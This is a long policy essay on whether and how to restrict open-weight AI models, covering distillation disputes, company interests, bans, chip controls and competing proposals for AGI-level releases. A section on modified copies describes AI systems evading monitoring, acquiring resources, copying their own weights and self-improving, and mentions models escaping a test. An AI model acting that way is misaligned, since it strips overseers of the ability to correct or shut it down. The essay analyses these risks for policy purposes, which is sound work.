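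In September three American security agencies supported the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies dated Moonshot's activity to at least mid-2025, a year before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

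Several Chinese developers have therefore probably used distillation on a large scale, but how much it contributed to K3 remains uncertain. The amount matters for security because, if distillation supplies much of a Chinese model's ability, American companies that block it should lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time. Blocking distillation wouldn't make a model that is already public any less dangerous. Just Security argued that a company complaining of stolen intellectual property should bring a trade case rather than rely on national-security powers.

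### Positions and business interests

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and was mostly about money and market power. Every large participant stood to gain or lose from the outcome.

| Company | Position in summer 2026 | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter; Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, led the public campaign | Sells chips to developers and hosts of every kind; publishes its own Nemotron models |
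| Microsoft | Organised the letter | Sells access to many developers' models through its cloud; also a large investor in OpenAI |
| Meta | Signed | Earns its money from advertising and gains from cheap AI; was preparing to publish a version of Muse Spark |
| Hugging Face | Signed; says open models let defenders work without anyone's permission | Built its business on distributing open models |
| OpenAI | Signed later; reportedly lobbied in private to restrict Chinese models | Sells access to closed models, faces cheaper Chinese competition and was planning to sell shares to the public |
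| Google | Signed later | Sells closed Gemini models, hosts other companies' models and publishes the smaller Gemma models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposes a ban on open weights but wants chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory tests; reportedly lobbied to restrict Chinese models | Sells access to closed models, faces cheaper Chinese competition and was planning to sell shares to the public |

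Anthropic's reported lobbying doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, because sanctions for distillation would restrict Chinese developers without banning open weights. OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with the letter it signed. One of its executives, Dean Ball, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. The article argues that free models are no threat if customers still value frontier abilities, and that if customers switch, they have decided the premium isn't worth paying. That argument overlooks distillation. If a cheap model gets part of its quality from an expensive one, customers who prefer the cheap model still depend on someone to pay for the expensive one.

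Having a commercial interest in an argument doesn't make it wrong. Microsoft earns money when customers run open models on its computers, but a hospital that keeps a downloaded copy can still use it if the supplier withdraws the model. Anthropic would gain if its cheaper competitors disappeared, but vaccines would take just as long to make. One side may be right about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers in a given field, even though companies on both sides profit from their predictions.

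A company's interest in a dispute is a reason to check its argument, because that interest affects what the company investigates and what it leaves out. For example, the letter sets no limit on how dangerous a published model may be, and Amodei's reply omits the order that had just cut off his customers, which was the best recent evidence for the letter's point about control. Checking matters most when outsiders can't see the underlying evidence, as with the account records behind Anthropic's accusations. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more trust. Microsoft and the other signatories admitted that nobody can recall published weights, and Amodei rejected a ban that he acknowledged would have protected American AI companies from competition.

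### Enforcing a ban on files people already have

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. That depends on what the government bans. It could stop large American cloud companies from offering K3, since there are few of them and they advertise what they sell. It could also forbid its own agencies and contractors to use the model. A ban on possessing the weights would be almost impossible to enforce. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte per parameter a copy takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive.

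Running K3 is much harder than copying it, because few organisations own suitable machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Large computing clusters are an obvious chokepoint. A rule for cloud companies would make it harder for an ordinary criminal to use K3, but hosts abroad could still offer it, and smaller models that run on an office computer need no host.

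Modified copies would also complicate a ban. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a version later hosted in Europe. The question is already a practical one, since Cursor built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They concluded that tracing renamed and adapted models would be far harder than finding hardware.

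The Entity List might not stop Americans from using a model either. Amazon began offering Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October, even though Z.AI is already on the list. The list mainly controls what American companies export, while an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Just Security called using export controls this way "puzzling".

Export controls fit American weights better, but only before publication. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights and excluded published ones, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. As another article in Just Security pointed out, extending such controls to open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. The models would then no longer be open. The June order against Fable 5 took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled every point of access. A licensing system might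 also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building in free-speech protections regardless.

A ban on American hosting could still reduce dependence on models that might contain hidden back doors, and cut the fees that Moonshot and Z.AI collect from American cloud companies. Losing that income might delay their next models or persuade the two companies to keep the weights secret. But the American companies that stopped using K3 would mostly be law-abiding, and some of them use it for defence.

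China can act before its developers publish. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that in October the government proposed export controls on the weights of large models trained on sensitive data, including models with at least two trillion parameters, such as K3. Officials cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. The proposal exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The government might therefore approve most releases, but it could refuse one before anyone outside the developer had a copy.

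### Chips, procurement and disclosure in December

By early December the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models for private use. An order made public in October had removed DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November the two House committees recommended extending the prohibition to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They also wanted to remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months earlier. That lag is slightly shorter than the one in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

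The White House and the Treasury have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would put pressure on companies without stopping them from using the models. Cursor has already told the House committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), the Treasury has also proposed prohibiting American investment in any Chinese company that develops AI, with comments due on 7 December.

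The administration has taken its strongest action on chips, as Amodei wanted. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and it tightens licensing for chip sales to five countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

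VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that some operators already providing such computing must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may now come in the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. He also expects developers to move to Chinese chips, which would make later American controls less effective.

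## Proposals for AGI-level models: publish, delay, restrict or stop

Chip controls may delay the next Chinese flagship models, but some developer will probably train an AGI-level model eventually and have to decide what to do with the weights. Proposals range from giving everyone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to forbidding anyone to build it. The main disagreement is over whether it is more dangerous for many people to have such a model or only a few.

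### Give it to everyone

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things, so he would rely on a balance of power instead. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. He most fears that leading laboratories will train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

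Wide distribution in this sense can include offering access to a model without publishing its weights. Meta would reach billions of people mainly through its own service, free or at low cost, and Zuckerberg promised to publish only "some" models. He also proposed that, before release, developers give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it engineers to repair critical systems. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

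He also promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people do with its AI. Meta would then give up much of the monitoring that makes a hosted model safer than a published one, although it could still correct or withdraw the model.

### Withhold it at first

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered models close to AGI-level capability, which perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, often as well as people or better. They thought open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Developers might safely publish them later, once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved.

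In the meantime, they would pursue the benefits of openness by other means. Outside researchers and auditors could get special access to test a closed model. A developer could release a model in stages and watch for problems, and the public could have a say in how companies develop and govern AI. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that these substitutes have shortcomings. Special access can give a researcher most of what the weights would, but none of the substitutes gives a hospital that wants it a model no supplier can withdraw.

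They did not expect every developer to cooperate, so they recommended that governments enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough.

### Prepare before it spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep track of who reaches the frontier because getting there takes enormous computing clusters. A fixed ability may be very expensive at first, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

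She therefore expects any attempt to indefinitely contain a fixed level of ability to become both invasive and ineffective. She calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it. They could help power and water operators rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made a similar case in 2024, urging adaptation alongside limits on what AI can do.

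Toner also supports short delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. Such delays are more important because the current lag in cybersecurity is a few months, which is long enough to patch a known flaw but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

### Guard the weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) favours the approach Toner criticises. It compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and proposes three ways to keep it from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, as DNA synthesis firms refuse orders for known pathogens.

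The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that governments can enforce rules on nuclear weapons, at great cost, partly because making a bomb takes enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Training an AI model takes chips, which are also physical, but the number needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. The trained model's weights are a file. The comparison with uranium therefore fits limits on training the next frontier model much better than limits on the spread of an existing one.

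Alexandr Wang joined Meta three months after publishing this strategy, and in October 2026 his division released Muse Spark Open. The release is consistent with the strategy if the model is below the capability level at which he thinks weights need protecting.

### Forbid anyone to build it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop the development of superintelligence whether or not anyone planned to publish it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill they introduced three weeks later, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". An AGI-level model that only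 equalled human performance would have met the earlier definition but might not meet the later one. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

The prohibition covers developing, distributing and acquiring such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, so it would apparently apply to people who download one. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping people design biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

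Weaker models would face a pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need the department's approval before release. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would forbid fine-tuning them. Meta used almost four times that much to train the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024, so a university apparently could not adapt its copy of that model during the pause, even if it had held the copy for years.

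Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. A ban using the earlier definition would lose much more of these benefits, because that definition could have covered models close to those people already use.

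### Choosing a threshold for release

A developer that publishes some models and withholds others needs a threshold for deciding which to publish. Zuckerberg's essay does not give the criteria Meta's directors will apply. In a September statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders cited two broader promises, Meta's to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to handle. He complained that neither company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promise. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell when such a promise applies.

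A capability threshold measures the danger more directly than the computing thresholds in most laws. To be usable, it has to specify the task, the tools and money available to the model, how much fine-tuning the testers do first, and what success rate is too high. For example, a developer might agree not to publish a model if, after specialists have spent $1 million fine-tuning it for the task, it can take over a hardened company network in more than 1 per cent of attempts.

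To be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 attempts without a success, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. These would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's hardest test. A frontier developer can easily afford this. Attackers will keep finding better ways to use the same weights, which is a harder problem. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts at release might succeed once in 20 two years later, so the limit has to be well below the success rate that would do serious harm today.

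### Nobody can undo publication

The arguments for and against publishing are easier to judge with their premises written out. Seger and colleagues' central argument for caution is roughly this:

1. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall them.
2. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later.
3. Tests before release can miss a serious danger.
4. Therefore, a developer that suspects a serious danger should wait until it knows more.

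The case for delay also requires that waiting cost less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose publication would be worth $1 billion a month to the public, the model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling $500 billion of damage, and six more months of testing would reveal that danger four times in five. Waiting would cost $6 billion and prevent $8 billion of expected damage, so it would be worthwhile. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent, waiting would prevent only $4 billion of expected damage and would not be worthwhile.

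Critics can also object that because tests can always miss something, the argument might justify withholding a model forever. A developer can partly answer this by naming in advance the tests and defences that would allow publication. Delay can do permanent damage too, if a company uses the time to gain a position that nobody can later take away. This objection has to be weighed case by case, and it is more serious for a model far ahead of its competitors than for one that several companies can match.

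### Biological attack may outpace defence

Biology provides the most worrying case for restricting a model:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen.
2. Even with the same model's help, producing and distributing a vaccine would take longer than making the pathogen.
3. Publication gives attackers the model as soon as it gives it to defenders, and attackers can remove the refusals.
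4. Therefore, publishing such a model could leave people unprotected for months or years.

Zuckerberg replies that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials, because he expects that to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful examples emerged, he would adjust the strategy.

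The point about physical materials is a good one, because a DNA supplier that refuses an order stops an attacker whichever model gave the advice. Toner recommends such screening too. But competing suppliers must also screen, and some attacks may need nothing a supplier would recognise as dangerous. The historical record is less reassuring, because it comes from a time when an attacker needed training that few people had. Waiting for examples of harm before acting is also a poor plan, because the first one could be a pandemic.

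Zuckerberg also repeats his argument that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, but more computing power does little to shorten vaccine trials or manufacturing.

### Modified copies that nobody controls

Published weights also worry people who think AI systems might escape human control:

1. A developer's safety tests apply to the version it tested.
2. Anyone with the weights can retrain a copy to pursue other goals and let it act unsupervised.
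3. Nobody can shut down copies they can't find.
4. Therefore, publishing even a well-behaved model could produce AI systems that nobody controls.

Seger and colleagues mention models that evade monitoring, obtain money and computing power, or copy their own weights, though they consider these abilities more speculative than help with weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch. That matters most in these cases, because there may be no human attacker for the police to find.

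Zuckerberg expects many AI agents with different goals to keep one another in check, as competing people and businesses do. This works best if the agents are different. If most of them are copies of two or three popular open-weight models, they may share the same flaws and fail together.

Zuckerberg also concedes that a system able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing. If it ran on 1 per cent of the world's AI computing while everyone else's systems stayed as they were, it would slightly exceed all of them combined, with the equivalent of 100 units against their 99. He proposes that companies commit most of their computing to people's own goals, but in this example even 99 per cent would not be enough. Publishing the improved model would let everyone catch up, which is an argument for openness, but it would also give everyone a system that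 can improve itself.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A draft bill on data centres quotes the statement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The prohibition would also cover closed models, and the Hugging Face intrusion supports including them, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test without anyone publishing their weights. Anyone who mainly fears loss of control therefore has more reason to restrict training than to restrict publication alone. Toner does not claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take power, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

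### Concentrated power

The main argument for publishing AGI-level weights is political:

1. An AGI-level model would give whoever holds it great economic and political power.
2. People with great power and no rivals tend to use it for themselves.
3. If developers keep such weights secret, a few companies and governments will hold all the copies.
4. Therefore, developers should publish them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, made this case in a post on X in October 2023. He wrote that Bengio, Hinton and others who warned of disaster were helping companies that were lobbying against open AI research. He argued that if they succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe in which a small number of companies controlled AI.

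But even if everyone has the same weights, those with more chips have more power. A company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while most people could run a small model or rent time on a large one. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he argues that governments and big companies will outmatch criminals, but it would also let them outmatch citizens. When Zuckerberg made the security argument in 2024, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use such models to keep power.

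Published weights would still let a newspaper that a government dislikes keep using its copy, and let small companies compete without permission from a larger one. But this would do much good only if the suppliers were independent of one another. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted a critic who supported open models as protection against hacking but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

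Dean Ball of OpenAI has objected that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, the developers most likely to survive are those with other income, such as Meta and Google, or government backing. That could leave even fewer developers at the frontier. People who want AI to advance more slowly may see the lost investment as an advantage, so they could use Ball's argument to support publication.

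Governments can also check the power of closed developers by requiring them to serve all customers on fair terms, admit auditors and accept outside directors. It is doubtful whether these requirements would restrain a company with the only AGI-level model, particularly if the government depended on that company for defence.

### Single points of failure

A narrower argument for publication concerns reliability:

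1. If important services depend on a few closed models, one fault or government order can disrupt all of them at once.
2. A copy on the user's own machine keeps working when the supplier's service does not.
3. Therefore, open-weight versions of such models should exist.

The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is strong evidence that such disruptions happen. But widely used weights can also be a single point of failure. If thousands of hospitals run the same open-weight model, a flaw in it affects them all, and no developer can repair every copy.

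The argument also doesn't require the most capable model to be open, since a weaker reserve model is enough for many tasks, as GLM-5.2 was for Hugging Face. Only services that depend on AGI-level ability would need an AGI-level reserve model, and there will be more of them as people give AI harder work.

### A test case: a model that can break into a hardened network

Suppose a developer finishes an open-weight model on 1 May 2027 and plans to publish it a month later. In its final tests, the model takes over a hardened company network with no human help. Closed models could already do this in AISI's 2026 tests, but until now nobody has been able to download a model that can.

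| Proposal | What happens to the weights | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | The developer publishes if the model meets its criteria | Developer's board; government engineers | From the first training checkpoints |
| Seger and colleagues | The developer withholds them at first and gives vetted defenders access | Developer, with a regulator to enforce the decision | After testing, before 1 June |
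| Toner | The developer may publish after a delay | Hospitals, software makers and governments | From the first warning in a closed model |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The developer guards them as long as they are dangerous | Developer's security staff; chip exporters; governments | From training onwards |
| Sanders and Casar | The developer may not train or release the model without approval | Congress and the president, then the new department | Before training |

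Zuckerberg's plan gives the government a few months to repair the systems it considers critical. After publication, a small company could also run the model against its own network to look for weaknesses. The run might cost a few hundred dollars, but replacing the weak systems it found would cost far more, and an attacker would have to pay only for the run. Widely available models may well make networks safer in the long term, as Zuckerberg expects, but less safe for the first year or two.

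If the developer followed Seger and colleagues' proposal, hospitals and security companies could use the model through a monitored service while the weights stayed secret. This would give defenders a head start, but it relies on the developer to give up the publicity and customers that a record-breaking release would bring. No American regulator could require the developer to keep the weights secret. California could act if publication broke the developer's own safety framework, but could not otherwise forbid the release. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory federal licensing of new models.

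On Toner's view, most of the useful time for preparing has passed by May 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about eight months before the open-weight model was ready. Her buffer begins even earlier, when experts can clearly forecast an ability, but such forecasts are unreliable. Anyone who trusted AISI's mistaken prediction about its hardest network would have started preparing too late. Governments should therefore probably start when an ability looks possible rather than likely.

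The Sanders and Casar bills could not stop this model in time. They were still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. If the sponsors reintroduce them, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump has described a race for superintelligence as winner-take-all and would almost certainly veto a ban. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democratic vote, the bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

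If the law were in force, the model might not count as superintelligence, because excelling at hacking does not amount to exceeding people in most fields. The department could still refuse approval or order the developer to remove the model's ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Nobody yet knows how to do that without damaging a model's programming skills.

If the developer is Chinese, Congress and California can do little. Beijing could block the release, especially if it adopts the export controls on weights that it proposed in October. American officials could warn companies, press hosts not to offer the model, and help hospitals strengthen their networks, though only the stronger networks would still help once an attacker had a copy.

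### Theft and other countries

Withholding weights protects people only if the weights stay secret. Suppose five companies each have a model with this ability, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing the weights to a thief or a careless employee. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 23 per cent in one year and 40 per cent over two. Hendrycks and colleagues consider known flaws in a company's computers fairly easy to repair, but they regard insiders, leaks by employees with ideological motives, and the conflict between security and productivity as much harder problems.

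The harm from a stolen model depends on who takes it. A spy agency has good reason to keep the model to itself, so its theft adds one dangerous holder. If an employee posts the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA in 2023, the result is the same as publication. Zuckerberg's older argument that foreign spies will steal the weights anyway is a weak reason to publish them, because publication also gives them to criminals.

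A delay can also end early if another developer publishes an equally capable model. If American companies agree to wait 12 months and a Chinese company publishes an equal model after five, the agreement has delayed attackers' access by only five months. The American companies may also lose customers to the Chinese model during the remaining seven. Each company can reasonably say that it would wait if the others did, but that it is publishing because they won't.

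An international agreement could change that. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states all have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Few companies can currently train a frontier model, so an agreement would have to bind only those few at first. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits on AI with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. That week Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

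Even a successful agreement would become harder to maintain because, as Toner points out, the cost of training a model with a given ability falls over time. If training a model with this ability costs $1 billion in 2027 and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $111 million in 2029 and $12 million in 2031. Inspectors who began with a dozen large companies would have to watch thousands of smaller ones. An agreement might realistically keep the ability from spreading for a few years, and hospitals would be safer afterwards only if they had used that time to replace their weakest systems.
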